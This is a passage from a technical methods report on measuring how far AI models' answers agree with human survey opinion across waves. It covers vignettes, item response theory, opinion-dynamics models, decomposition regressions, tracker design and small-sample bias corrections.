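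Suppose a model's habit of agreeing adds 0.5 to its log-odds of a yes on every question. If all discriminations are 1, its estimated position will be 0.5 too high, by the same algebra as before. This error cancels when researchers compare two waves if the habit stays constant. But if an update removes the habit between waves, the model appears to move by 0.5 even though its views haven't changed. Researchers can use reverse-worded anchors to detect the habit.

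Models can also react to changes that people would hardly notice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to language models and found that answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or whether the prompt said "organisation" or "organization". Correcting a spelling mistake between waves could therefore make an anchor drift for models but not for people.

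### Anchoring vignettes

Instead of assuming that people use an answer scale in the same way, researchers can measure how they use it. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Their main example asks how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. In the vignettes, everyone lacks clean drinking water:

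- Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is likely to win.
- Jane could vote for such a candidate but thinks it would be futile, because the government is certain to win.
- Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

The simplest correction replaces a person's own rating with its place among the vignettes, from 1 (below Moses) to 7 (above Alison), with even numbers for ties. Suppose a respondent rates herself 3 out of 5 in both waves. In wave 1 she gives Moses 1, Jane 2 and Alison 4, so she falls between Jane and Alison and scores 5. In wave 2 she gives them 2, 4 and 5, so she falls between Moses and Jane and scores 3. Because her standards changed, her self-rating stayed the same even though her position declined.

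King and colleagues tested a set of five vignettes on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002, soon after Mexican voters removed a party that had governed for 71 years. In the raw answers, Mexicans reported having less say in government than Chinese respondents. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

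The method rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the situation in a vignette in the same way. Later tests, mostly in health surveys, have often contradicted them:

- Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, rejected both assumptions for older people in England who rated their physical and mental functioning, although a less strict test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.
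- *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) reports encouraging results for response consistency but substantial violations of vignette equivalence between countries and social groups.
- *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* covers eight countries in Africa and Asia. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, but vignette equivalence held within some of them.

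A tracker that follows one country doesn't have to compare countries, but it does need the vignettes to keep their meaning over time. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which describes an attempt to use vignettes in a study that followed patients, found that the two assumptions conflict. More detail helps everyone picture the same situation but makes it harder for patients to identify with the imaginary person.

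The number of vignettes required is another obstacle. King estimates that each survey question would need 5 to 12, so he suggests giving them to only a small subset of respondents. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested pictures as a less demanding alternative to text.

For an agreement tracker, vignettes suit questions such as "How strict are your country's rules on AI?" Respondents and models could also rate imaginary countries whose rules the survey describes. If people rate the same imaginary country as strict in wave 1 and lax in wave 2, their standards have shifted. But vignettes correct only for how people use the answer options. King and colleagues assume that everyone understands the question the same way, so vignettes would not help if the meaning of "AI" had changed.

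### Too few models to detect drift

Finding drift on a match scale also requires reliable estimates of how hard each question is to match, and these depend on the number and variety of models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested this with simulated data, for which they knew the true values. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks and three common IRT models, and covered 18,000 conditions. They compared four estimation tools:

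- **Marginal maximum likelihood** is the classical method. It averages over the possible abilities of the AI models while estimating the questions' parameters.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo** draws many plausible sets of parameters, which is slow but shows how uncertain they are.
- **Variational inference** replaces that sampling with a faster approximation.
- **A pseudo-Siamese network** is a neural network that estimates the traits and the question parameters together.

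The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the tools that could handle that size sometimes gave unreliable question parameters and model rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. An agreement tracker is likely to have both problems, since it may cover a handful of models from a few companies, with similar models clustered together.

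*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they represented only 50 combinations of model family and size. Question difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992, so estimates from 500 models were very stable. But both halves contained the same families, so the correlation doesn't show that the same questions would be hard for models from other developers.

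A rough calculation shows how little a small set of models can reveal. If respondents' traits are known and about half of them match people on a question, the standard error of its difficulty is $1/\sqrt{n \times 0.25}$ for a discrimination of 1. The smallest detectable shift between waves is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference:

| Respondents per wave | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable shift | Equivalent change from 50% |
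|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models | 0.94 | 2.6 | to 93% |
| 100 models | 0.28 | 0.8 | to 69% |
| 1,000 people | 0.09 | 0.25 | to 56% |

The last row is for an opinion scale, so its percentages are of yes answers instead of matches. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) found a similar limit in data from an online learning system. A typical question had about five answers per period, so the share of correct answers would have had to jump from 50% to 92% to be detectable as a change.

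With nine models, the drift in the five-anchor example would go unnoticed on a match scale, because 1.1 is well below 2.6. Adding questions would not make the estimate for any single anchor more precise, and rerunning the same nine models would only remove run-to-run noise. A tracker of this size can test for drift in the human answers, where it has enough respondents, and use replays to compare the models' raw agreement on each question.

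## Estimating all the sources in one model

Replays, weighting and linking each deal with one source of change. Political scientists have long tracked public opinion with polls that put different questions to different samples, and some of their methods estimate several sources of change together. A similar regression can be built for agreement data.

### Policy mood

James Stimson's "policy mood" measures how far Americans lean left or right on government policy. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) uses 154 survey questions from 1952 to 2016. No single question covers the whole period because pollsters ask about what is on the political agenda at the time. They asked about fear of domestic communism in the early 1950s and never again, and about climate change only in recent decades. Of the 10,010 possible combinations of question and year, 67%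 had no data.

His solution is to compare each question only with itself. If $x_{it}$ is the percentage of left-leaning answers to question $i$ in year $t$, leaving out neutral ones, the ratio

$$r_{ikl} = \frac{x_{ik}}{x_{il}}$$

shows how opinion differed between years $k$ and $l$. Suppose support for national health insurance was 50% in 2000 and 55% in 2004, while support for reducing income gaps was 60% in 2004 and 63% in 2008. Set the mood in 2008 at 100. The second question puts 2004 at 100 × 60/63 = 95.2, and the first then puts 2000 at 95.2 × 50/55 = 86.6, although pollsters asked neither question in both 2000 and 2008.

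With more questions, the algorithm averages their ratios and gives more weight to questions that follow the overall series closely. Working backward gives later years more influence, so the algorithm also works forward from the first year, averages the two series, and converts the result back into percentages.

The algorithm also smooths the series, by replacing each year's value with a mixture of that value and the previous year's:

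$$\tilde x_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1}$$

The data determine $\alpha$. Stimson reasons that opinion usually changes gradually, while sampling error makes polls jump around. But smoothing also blurs real jumps. With $\alpha = 0.7$, a sudden rise from 50 to 60 appears as a rise to 57 in the first year.

In a test with five artificial questions and a known trend, the estimates correlated with the true trend at 0.983 or higher. The test was easy because the artificial questions differed from the trend only by sampling error, while real questions also move independently of it.

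Policy mood's main weakness for an agreement tracker is that it uses only overall percentages. If younger people make up more of the sample than before, the resulting pool change looks like a change in mood.

### Opinion by group

Caughey and Warshaw (2015), in *Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model*, estimate opinion separately for each group. Older polls rarely asked enough questions to place individual respondents on a scale, but the answers of everyone in a group, such as women in Ohio, can be enough to place the group's average. The main equation is

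$$\pi_{gqt} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\theta_{gt} - \kappa_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{gqt}$ is the share of group $g$ that says yes to question $q$ in year $t$, and $\bar\theta_{gt}$ is the group's average position. The threshold $\kappa_q$ is the average position at which a group splits evenly on the question. $\sigma_q$ is the question's noise, which is small when the question discriminates well, and $\sigma_\theta$ is the spread of positions within a group. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. If $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are both 1, 64% of a group with an average position of 0.5 will say yes to a question with a threshold of 0, and 36% will say yes to one with a threshold of 1.

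A second set of equations connects groups and years. In simplified form,

$$\bar\theta_{gt} \sim N(\xi_t + x_g^\top\gamma_t,\ \tau^2), \qquad \xi_t \sim N(\xi_{t-1},\ \omega^2)$$

where $\xi_t$ is the general level of opinion, $x_g$ lists the group's characteristics, and $\gamma_t$ holds their effects, which also start each year from the previous year's values. As in MRP, the model pulls a small group's estimate toward what its characteristics predict. It also pulls a year with few polls toward the year before. The size of $\omega$ controls how far opinion can easily move in a year. Post-stratification then combines the groups into a state or national figure.

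*Supplementary Materials for "Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion"* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2014) applies the method to support for the New Deal between 1936 and 1952 and to confidence in the Supreme Court by state. It also describes an extension that would allow for item drift by letting a question's parameters change over time. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (Chen, Montgomery and Garnett, 2025) goes further by estimating the shape of each question's response curve from the data.

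Stimson compared his mood series with Caughey and Warshaw's and found a correlation of 0.783. That is fairly good agreement, given that Caughey and Warshaw excluded questions that ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now, which are an important part of Stimson's series. Both series could still share an error, such as one caused by a slow change in who answers polls, because a correlation only shows that they rise and fall together.

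The two methods also interpret gaps in support between questions differently. If 60% of people support one policy and 40% another, an item response model places both questions on the same scale and treats the second as harder to agree with. Stimson's method allows that the questions may measure different things.

### Pollster effects

Neither policy mood nor the equations above have a term for how each pollster works. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, estimates such "house effects" for the 2004 Australian election, using 66 polls by five organisations. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in the results. In his model, poll $p$ by organisation $j$ on day $t$ gives

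$$y_p \sim N(\xi_t + d_j,\ s_p^2), \qquad \xi_t \sim N(\xi_{t-1},\ \omega^2)$$

where $\xi_t$ is true support for the governing Coalition, $d_j$ is the organisation's bias, and $s_p$ is the poll's sampling error. The second equation again smooths opinion over time.

The polls alone can't determine the level of support, because adding 3 points to every $\xi_t$ and subtracting 3 from every $d_j$ gives the same predictions. Jackman solved this by fixing support on election day at the actual result, 52.74%. An online poll had understated the Coalition by 5.7 points on average and a mostly face-to-face poll by 4.9, while one of the telephone polls was almost exactly right.

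Without an election result, analysts often assume that the biases average zero. Here they averaged −2.8 points, so assuming zero would have put Coalition support almost 3 points too low. An agreement tracker has no equivalent of an election result, so it can estimate how one survey method differs from another, but not how far either is from what people really think about AI.

The pollster effect corresponds to procedure change. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) models one pollster's change of method with a second term that applies only to that pollster's later polls. The analysis can separate this term from a change in opinion because other pollsters were working over the same period. The new method made no difference for the party New Zealand First, whose support the pollster continued to understate by about 1.5 points.

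### A regression for agreement data

An agreement model can combine these ideas. Take every respondent's answer to a yes/no question, draw an answer from each model version, and record 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. For respondent $i$, who belongs to group $g$ and answered in wave $t$, the regression is

$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{logit}\Pr(y_{iqv} = 1) ={}& \mu + \alpha_v + \gamma_g + \delta_t + \eta_q + u_i \\ &+ (\alpha\eta)_{vq} + (\gamma\eta)_{gq} + (\delta\eta)_{tq} \\ &+ (\alpha\gamma\eta)_{vgq} + (\alpha\delta\eta)_{vtq}\end{aligned}$$

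| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | General level of matching, in log-odds |
| $\alpha_v$ | How much more or less often version $v$ matches people |
| $\gamma_g$ | How much easier or harder group $g$ is to match |
| $\delta_t$ | How much easier or harder people are to match in wave $t$ |
| $\eta_q$ | How much easier or harder question $q$ is to match |
| $u_i$ | How much easier or harder respondent $i$ is to match than others in the group |
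| $(\alpha\eta)_{vq}$ | Version $v$ doing unusually well or badly on question $q$ |
| $(\gamma\eta)_{gq}$, $(\delta\eta)_{tq}$ | Group $g$, or people in wave $t$, being unusually easy or hard to match on question $q$ |
| $(\alpha\gamma\eta)_{vgq}$ | Version $v$ being closer to some groups than to others on question $q$ |
| $(\alpha\delta\eta)_{vtq}$ | A change in opinion on question $q$ helping or hurting version $v$ in particular |

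The question effects and the interactions are multilevel terms, so the regression pulls poorly measured ones toward zero.

The last interaction is easy to overlook. If a model says yes with probability $m$ and a share $o$ of people say yes, the chance of a match is

$$mo + (1-m)(1-o) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(m - \tfrac12\right)\left(o - \tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose support for a policy rises from 55% to 66%. A model that always answers yes goes from matching 55% of respondents to matching 66%, and one that always answers no goes from 45% to 34%. Without the interaction between version, wave and question, these changes would cancel and the regression would show no opinion change. If groups change their opinions at different rates, the regression must also include interactions between group, wave and question.

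### From fitted values to four parts

Once fitted, the regression predicts the chance of a match, $\hat p_{vgtq}$, for every combination of version, group, wave and question. The overall score is

$$S = \sum_q w_q \sum_g p_g\, \hat p_{vgtq}$$

with $w_q$ the weight of each question and $p_g$ each group's share of the pool. Changing $v$ gives the model change, changing $t$ the opinion change, changing $p_g$ the pool change and changing $w_q$ the mix change.

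If the regression fits the running example perfectly, it gives these percentages of matches:

| | A, younger | A, older | B, younger | B, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, wave 1 opinions | 62 | 44 | 53 | 50 |
| Old model, wave 2 opinions | 65 | 47 | 53 | 50 |
| New model, wave 1 opinions | 60 | 45 | 54 | 50 |
| New model, wave 2 opinions | 62.5 | 47.5 | 54 | 50 |

With equal group shares and equal topic weights, the first row averages 52.25. The last row, with wave 2's shares and weights, averages 54.10. Here is the rise of 1.85 points in two of the possible orders:

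| | Model, opinions, pool, mix | Mix, pool, opinions, model |
|---|---|---|
| Model change | 0 | +0.13 |
| Opinion change | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Pool change | +1.90 | +1.35 |
| Mix change | −1.30 | −0.38 |
| Total | +1.85 | +1.85 |

A joint model doesn't remove the dependence on order, so the analyst still has to report a range or a Shapley average.

In the second order, the new model's effect is slightly positive here but was −2.5 in the earlier calculation, because this regression measures person-level agreement. On topic B, the new model answers yes 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the old model. It is therefore further from the public's split of 57 to 43, but it matches individual respondents slightly more often because most of them say yes. To divide the distributional score instead, an analyst can fit similar regressions to people's and models' yes answers, then put the fitted percentages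 into the original formula.

### The tie between version and date

All of this depends on having the right combinations of data. Suppose each wave tested only the model that was current at the time, with the same questions and the same mix of respondents:

| | Wave 1 answers | Wave 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | not scored |
| New model | not scored | 66 |

The 6-point rise could be +6 from the model and 0 from opinions, or 0 and +6, or +10 and −4. In the regression, adding any number to the new version's effect and subtracting it from the wave 2 effect leaves every prediction unchanged. More respondents wouldn't help separate the two effects, just as they wouldn't help when all the anchors drift together.

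Scoring both models against both waves' answers breaks the tie:

| | Wave 1 answers | Wave 2 answers | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| New model | 63 | 66 | +3 |
| Model change | +3 | +2 | |

The model change is now +3 or +2, depending on the public, and the opinion change is +4 or +3, depending on the model. If the old model had become unavailable before anyone could run it on the second set of answers, we could still estimate +3 for the model and +3 for opinions from the other three cells. We would have to assume that the two changes don't interact, and we need the fourth cell to test that.

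Comparing every model version with every survey wave doesn't help if the waves have no questions in common. Suppose every model scores 6 points higher on wave 2's 20 questions than on wave 1's 20 different ones. The public may have moved toward the models, or the models may match public answers more easily on the new questions. The same problem arises if one wave surveys only Americans and the next only Egyptians. If the survey method changes at the same time as the wave, its effect also can't be separated from change over time unless both methods are run in parallel. Shared questions have to link all the waves, either directly or through other waves.

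A multilevel regression will produce an answer even when the data can't. Suppose questions typically differ from one another by 10 points (one standard deviation). The averages of two random sets of 20 questions then typically differ by about 3.2 points, a variance of 10. If the analyst assumes that opinion typically moves by $\tau$ points between waves, the regression attributes a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + 10)$ of the 6-point gap to opinions:

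| Assumed typical opinion change | Estimated opinion change | Attributed to easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 points | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 points | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The software would print all three results without a warning. With dozens of waves, the data can help estimate $\tau$, but with two waves the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. Analysts can check for this by refitting the model under a few different assumptions and seeing whether the division changes.

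### Age, period and cohort

A similar problem prevents demographers from separating the effects of age, survey year and year of birth. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives an example about American party identification. Suppose the whole country becomes 1 point more Democratic each year, people become 1 point more Republican with each year of age, and each birth cohort is 1 point more Republican than the one born a year earlier. The three trends cancel exactly, so the data would look the same as if nothing had changed.

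An agreement tracker has the same problem if it tries to measure how models age. A model's time since release is the date of the wave minus the release date. Suppose every model loses 1 point of agreement with each passing year, and in any given wave, models score 2 points higher for each year later that they came out. Many combinations of trends fit, including these:

| Time since release | Date of the wave | Release date |
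|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | +2 |
| +1 | −2 | +3 |

The figures are points per year. In the first row, models go out of date while the public as a whole gets no harder to match. In the second, models don't go out of date, but the public gets harder for every model to match. Scoring every model against every wave doesn't distinguish these explanations. We can still separate model change from opinion change, because that only uses the version and the date.

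Only the straight-line trends are tied together in this way. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that departures from a straight line can be estimated without further assumptions. A tracker could therefore detect a sudden loss of agreement across all models in one wave, even if it couldn't determine the source of a steady decline.

*In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* points out that any complete solution needs an assumption that the data cannot test. Priors that pull the effects toward smooth or small values make such an assumption implicitly. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows with simulated data that such priors can bias the estimates.

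It is more transparent to state assumptions about the direction of the trends and report the range of values they allow. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) does this, assuming among other things that exclusion increases with age and declines over time. In the example, if a model's agreement never rises with time since release and never falls with a later release date, the trend for time since release lies between −2 and 0, the trend for release date between 0 and +2, and the trend for the wave between −1 and +1.

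### Benefits over simple swaps

Replays and reweighting are easier to check than a large regression, and with plenty of data in every cell they give nearly the same results. The regression is most useful when some cells have little data. In Jackman's study, combining and smoothing the polls late in the campaign made each daily estimate about as precise as a poll of 3,000 people, though most of the polls had around 1,000 respondents. An agreement tracker could similarly improve its estimate for a small age group by using that group's answers in neighbouring waves.

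The regression can also be used to estimate the uncertainty in each of the four parts. The analyst draws 1,000 plausible sets of fitted values, calculates the four parts for each set, and reports the middle 95% of the results. Analysts who use a simple swap often treat the percentages as exact.

These intervals are correct only if the analysis accounts for each human answer appearing several times. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question on which opinion is evenly split, and five model versions all give the same answer. The data contain 5,000 comparisons but only 1,000 independent answers. The standard error of the match rate is 1.6 percentage points, but a regression that treats all 5,000 comparisons as independent would give 0.7. The respondent term $u_i$ doesn't fully correct for this, because two versions can also give opposite answers. Resampling whole respondents, with all their comparisons,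 does correct for it.

Having few versions is another limit. In a simulated example with three models rating text, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimates the variance between models' average ratings at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The data therefore give very little information about how much models in general differ. The interaction between models and responses is estimated much more precisely (0.154, interval 0.126 to 0.191) because there were many responses. A tracker with a few versions should estimate the effect of each one rather than make claims about updates in general.

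### Smoothing and the single dimension

Smoothing makes sense for public opinion but not for models, which change abruptly when a developer releases a new version. If a tracker smooths the agreement score itself, part of a model update's effect will appear in the wrong wave. Smoothing public opinion can also make a sudden reaction to an event, such as an AI accident, appear late in the estimates. Publishing the unsmoothed percentages next to the fitted ones lets readers see where they differ.

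Caughey and Warshaw's basic model also assumes that one dimension describes opinion on all the questions. *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood* (Stimson, 2012) reports two highly correlated dimensions in American policy preferences, economic and cultural. The match regression's question effects can represent opposite movements on the two dimensions, but the regression still pulls estimates for poorly measured questions toward the average. In *Policy Moods*, Stimson and Coggins calculate separate series for specific policy areas from a database of nearly 400 questions.

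### Has anyone fitted this model?

No published study of human-AI agreement appears to have estimated the effects of version, respondent group, date and question together. Several have used parts of the model:

- *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) has the right kind of outcome, a logistic regression of whether the AI's classification of a piece of text matched a human's. It covers 8,281 comparisons and includes gender, task, person and team, but not version or date. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender.
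- *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses regressions to explain how well models match individual survey answers, with the model and the method of obtaining answers as predictors. It fits each survey separately, so it can't estimate a date effect. Restricting the model to the listed answers lowered the score by 0.165 in a German survey from 2017 and 0.287 in one from 2025, but made no significant difference in an American survey from 2016.
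- Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert answers. Their regression attributed 41% of the variation to the model, 14% to the question and 9% to the person. It had no interaction between model and question, although Gemini was by far the best model on reasoning and as poor as most of the others on professional knowledge.
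- *Machine individuality* (2026) does include such an interaction, in a study of how models rate words.

Some researchers have already collected data comparing several models with surveys from several dates. Liu and colleagues did so for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but they reported average scores for each wave instead of fitting a joint model. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) scores several models against each year of a survey of security professionals and finds low agreement with no steady trend.

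*ChronoCulture* (2026) compares six models with surveys from several years. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48% of cases. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that average agreement was highest with the latest wave, because the newest survey can be the most common match even if it is the closest in fewer than half of cases.

A joint model can estimate the effect of updates only if the data also include successive versions of AI models from the same developer. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, studies that use AI in place of survey respondents usually report only one version of each model.

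## Designing a tracker that can tell the sources apart

A team has to plan how to separate the sources before it collects any data, because a regression can't recover a comparison that nobody recorded. In the design below, the team surveys 1,500 people every six months and follows a few AI models. These sizes are only examples, but each element needs to hold one source of change constant while another varies.

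### The first waves

Before wave 1, the team writes 40 anchor questions that mirror the topics of the whole survey, and keeps ten of them unpublished. Another 30 questions rotate. A total of 70 is realistic, since the 15 waves of Pew's panel used in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) had 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions each.

In wave 1, the team recruits 1,500 people and randomly assigns a third of them to one interview, a third to two and a third to three. Everyone answers the anchors first, in a fixed order, and reports their age, education and chatbot use. The team also asks each current model every question 100 times, using a dated snapshot, and saves the full responses. It does the same with an open-weight control model and runs a null test.

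The models should also answer any questions the team is holding in reserve for later waves, since the old versions may be unavailable by then. Some models have no dated snapshot. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had to query Claude Sonnet 5 under a name that can point to different versions over time, so they based their main results on models whose versions they could fix.

Wave 2 begins with a replay, in which the team scores the new models against wave 1's answers to measure model change with the public held constant. The team then interviews the 1,000 people due to return and 500 new recruits, and runs the old snapshots, the new ones and the control on all of wave 2's questions. Because everyone in wave 1 was new to the survey, the first trend figure should use only the new recruits from wave 2. From wave 3 onward, each wave has equal numbers of people on their first, second and third interviews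 (before dropout), so panel conditioning mostly cancels out.

The team adds ten rotating questions in each wave and keeps each set for three waves. During the first two, it checks whether the new questions behave consistently alongside the anchors. Only the change between their second and third waves counts toward the trend, following the rule NAEP's analysts recommended after the 1986 reading anomaly. Each trend figure is therefore based on the 40 anchors and ten rotating questions.

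### When the method has to change

When a survey changes its method, the old and new methods should run side by side for a time. Smith et al. (2024), in *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, recommend starting with a small experiment inside the survey, then enlarging the group that uses the new method, and finally keeping a small group on the old one. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, describe how Australia's labour force survey introduced computer-assisted interviewing in stages. The new method covered 10% of the sample at first, and the share of interviewers using it rose to 40% in February 2004, 70% in June and 100% in August.

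Van den Brakel and colleagues warn against adjusting the new method during the run, because any adjustment makes the comparison out of date. They also advise deciding in advance whether to measure the total effect or its parts. If a tracker changes both its recruitment and its questionnaire, two groups are enough to measure the combined effect, but separating the two effects takes four smaller groups.

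Parallel runs take a lot of resources. Britain's Office for National Statistics is running its old and new labour force surveys side by side. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, write that this affects the quality of both surveys and takes resources from other statistics. Earlier in the year, a shortage of telephone interviewers left the old survey with fewer interviews than planned. The office judged in July that the new survey was not ready, and it now expects to switch in November 2027 if the evidence supports it.

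### What each element buys

| Element | Source it isolates | Loss if the team drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Archived individual human answers | Model change | No replay of new models on old publics, and no reweighting or rescreening of old answers |
| Old snapshots and saved responses | Opinion and pool change, against a fixed model | The model version and the date change together |
| Open-weight control | Procedure change on the model's side | A fault in the team's own software can look like an update |
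| Background questions | Pool change | New kinds of respondents look like new opinions |
| New recruits in every wave | Panel conditioning and dropout | An ageing panel that answers differently with practice |
| Returning members | Opinion change within the same people | No view of who changed, and weaker tests of chatbots' influence |
| Fixed anchor block | Mix change | No comparison on constant questions |
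| Rotating questions | None directly | The survey misses new issues |
| Parallel run | Procedure change on the human side | A break in the trend |

If money is short, the tracker should drop the rotating questions first and the returning members second. Without returning members, the survey becomes a repeated cross-section, which still supports the four-way split. The tracker should drop the archives last, because they cost very little and nobody can recreate them later.

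### Reading the patterns

| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The score jumps on a release date against frozen human answers, while the control stays level | Model change | The provider changed a filter or default setting on the same day |
| All models, including the control, shift against frozen human answers | Procedure change on the model's side | Some of the other models were also updated |
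| An old snapshot agrees more with the new wave, in every group and on most anchors | Opinion change | The anchors changed meaning, or AI wrote some of the answers |
| The rise disappears after weighting to the old population | Pool change | The population itself changed, so the rise is real for today's public |
| The rise is confined to new recruits | Pool change from different recruitment | Opinion moved, but returning members repeated their earlier answers |
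| The rise is confined to returning members | Conditioning or selective dropout | Opinion moved, but a change in recruitment hid it among new members |
| The overall score rises but the anchors stay level | Mix change | Agreement on the new questions had really risen before anyone asked them |
| One anchor moves and the rest do not | Item drift | People changed their minds about that issue |
| Every model's score shifts in the wave that introduced a new survey method | Procedure change on the human side | Opinion moved between the same two waves |
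| A group's score rises as its sample grows | Sample-size bias | The group's opinions moved toward the model |

Some of these rival explanations are easy to test. Running the old and new survey methods side by side shows whether the new method caused the change, and keystroke records help identify AI-written answers. No tracker design can rule out certain others, such as all the anchors changing meaning at once.

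### Why larger samples score higher

The last pattern in the table comes from arithmetic. Suppose exactly half the public says yes to a question and a model gives 50%, so true agreement is perfect. A sample of 100 people will rarely split 50 to 50. It might give 46% or 55%, and either result lowers the score, because a distance can't be negative and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The expected agreement is

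$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

where $h$ is true support and $n$ the number of respondents. That gives 0.960 for 100 people and 0.987 for 1,000. A tracker that expanded its sample tenfold would gain 2.7 points on this question, about half the rise in the running example, even if nothing else had changed.

The bias fades as the true gap grows, because sampling error then rarely carries the sample past the model's percentage. With support at 50%:

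| Model's true gap | Expected agreement, 100 people | Expected agreement, 1,000 people | True agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 96.0 | 98.7 | 100 |
| 5 points | 94.2 | 95.0 | 95 |
| 10 points | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90 |

A small sample therefore also understates improvement. If a model went from 10 points off to exactly right, the measured gain with 100 respondents would be about 6 points instead of 10.

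Sampling noise inflates the measured error most for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had eight models imitate Americans with particular combinations of traits. Rare combinations, such as Republican atheists, seemed the hardest to imitate before sampling noise was subtracted. The models' average error for Republican atheists was 0.277 (in total variation distance), but 0.099 of that was noise from the small number of them in the survey. The remaining 0.178 was lower than the error for a typical group.

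Sampling the model's answers adds noise too. In early work, Metaxa and Engler suggest repeating a prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result, but that is too few for estimating percentages. With 1,000 respondents and 25 runs of a model whose true rate of yes answers is 50%, expected agreement is about 0.92 instead of 1. With 100 runs, it is about 0.96. Survey weights have a similar effect because they reduce the effective sample size, which they roughly halved in the Pew data.

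### A correction

Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones, because sampling error adds a known amount to them on average. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use this property to measure how distinctive real groups are, and it carries over to the gap between a model and the public:

$$\text{corrected squared gap} = (m - \hat h)^2 - \frac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the share of yes answers in the sample. If the model is exactly right and support is 50%, the squared gap averages 0.0025 with 100 people, and the correction subtracts almost exactly that. With 1,000 people, both figures are 0.00025. If the true gap is 10 points, the squared gap averages 0.0125 with 100 people, and the correction reduces this to the true 0.01. The corrected average no longer depends on sample size. When the model's percentage comes from a limited number of runs, the team also subtracts a matching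 term for the runs.

The result for a single question can be negative, so the team should average over questions before interpreting it. The squared gap also penalises large misses more heavily than the original score does. A team that wants to keep the original score can instead draw the same number of respondents at random from each wave, calculate the score, and average over many draws. Some bias remains, but it no longer changes just because the sample grew.

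Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, proposes a way to estimate how large a Wasserstein distance chance alone would produce, for questions with any number of options. The analyst pools the two sets of answers, shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this hundreds of times. In Hung's simulations, the resulting test raised a false alarm in 4.4 to 5.1% of cases, close to the intended 5%.

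Subtracting the average shuffled distance from the observed distance does not give an unbiased estimate of the true distance. When the true gap is 25 points, for example, there is almost no bias to remove, so subtracting 4 points would inflate agreement from 75 to 79. For this reason, Hung offers a version of the subtraction only as a description. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) also uses this subtraction, in testing whether language models can produce realistic random numbers.

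Ordinary bootstrapping, which resamples the existing respondents, does not remove the bias either. As Hung explains, the data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds more. The resulting intervals show how much the score varies around a figure that is already too low.

Comparing people with people is a simpler check. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) randomly split human answers to a psychological scale into halves and found a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 between them. Language models' answers differed from the human ones by 0.19 on average, but the central 95% of model configurations ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. Some configurations were as close to people as one half of the sample was to the other. However, half-samples exaggerate the noise, since Rennard and Xypolopoulos show that two halves differ by about twice as much as the full sample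 differs from the truth.

### Putting the errors together

Three kinds of chance affect a change in the score: which people are sampled, which questions are asked, and how the model's answers vary from run to run. Sampling more people reduces only the first, adding questions reduces only the second, and running the model more times reduces only the third.

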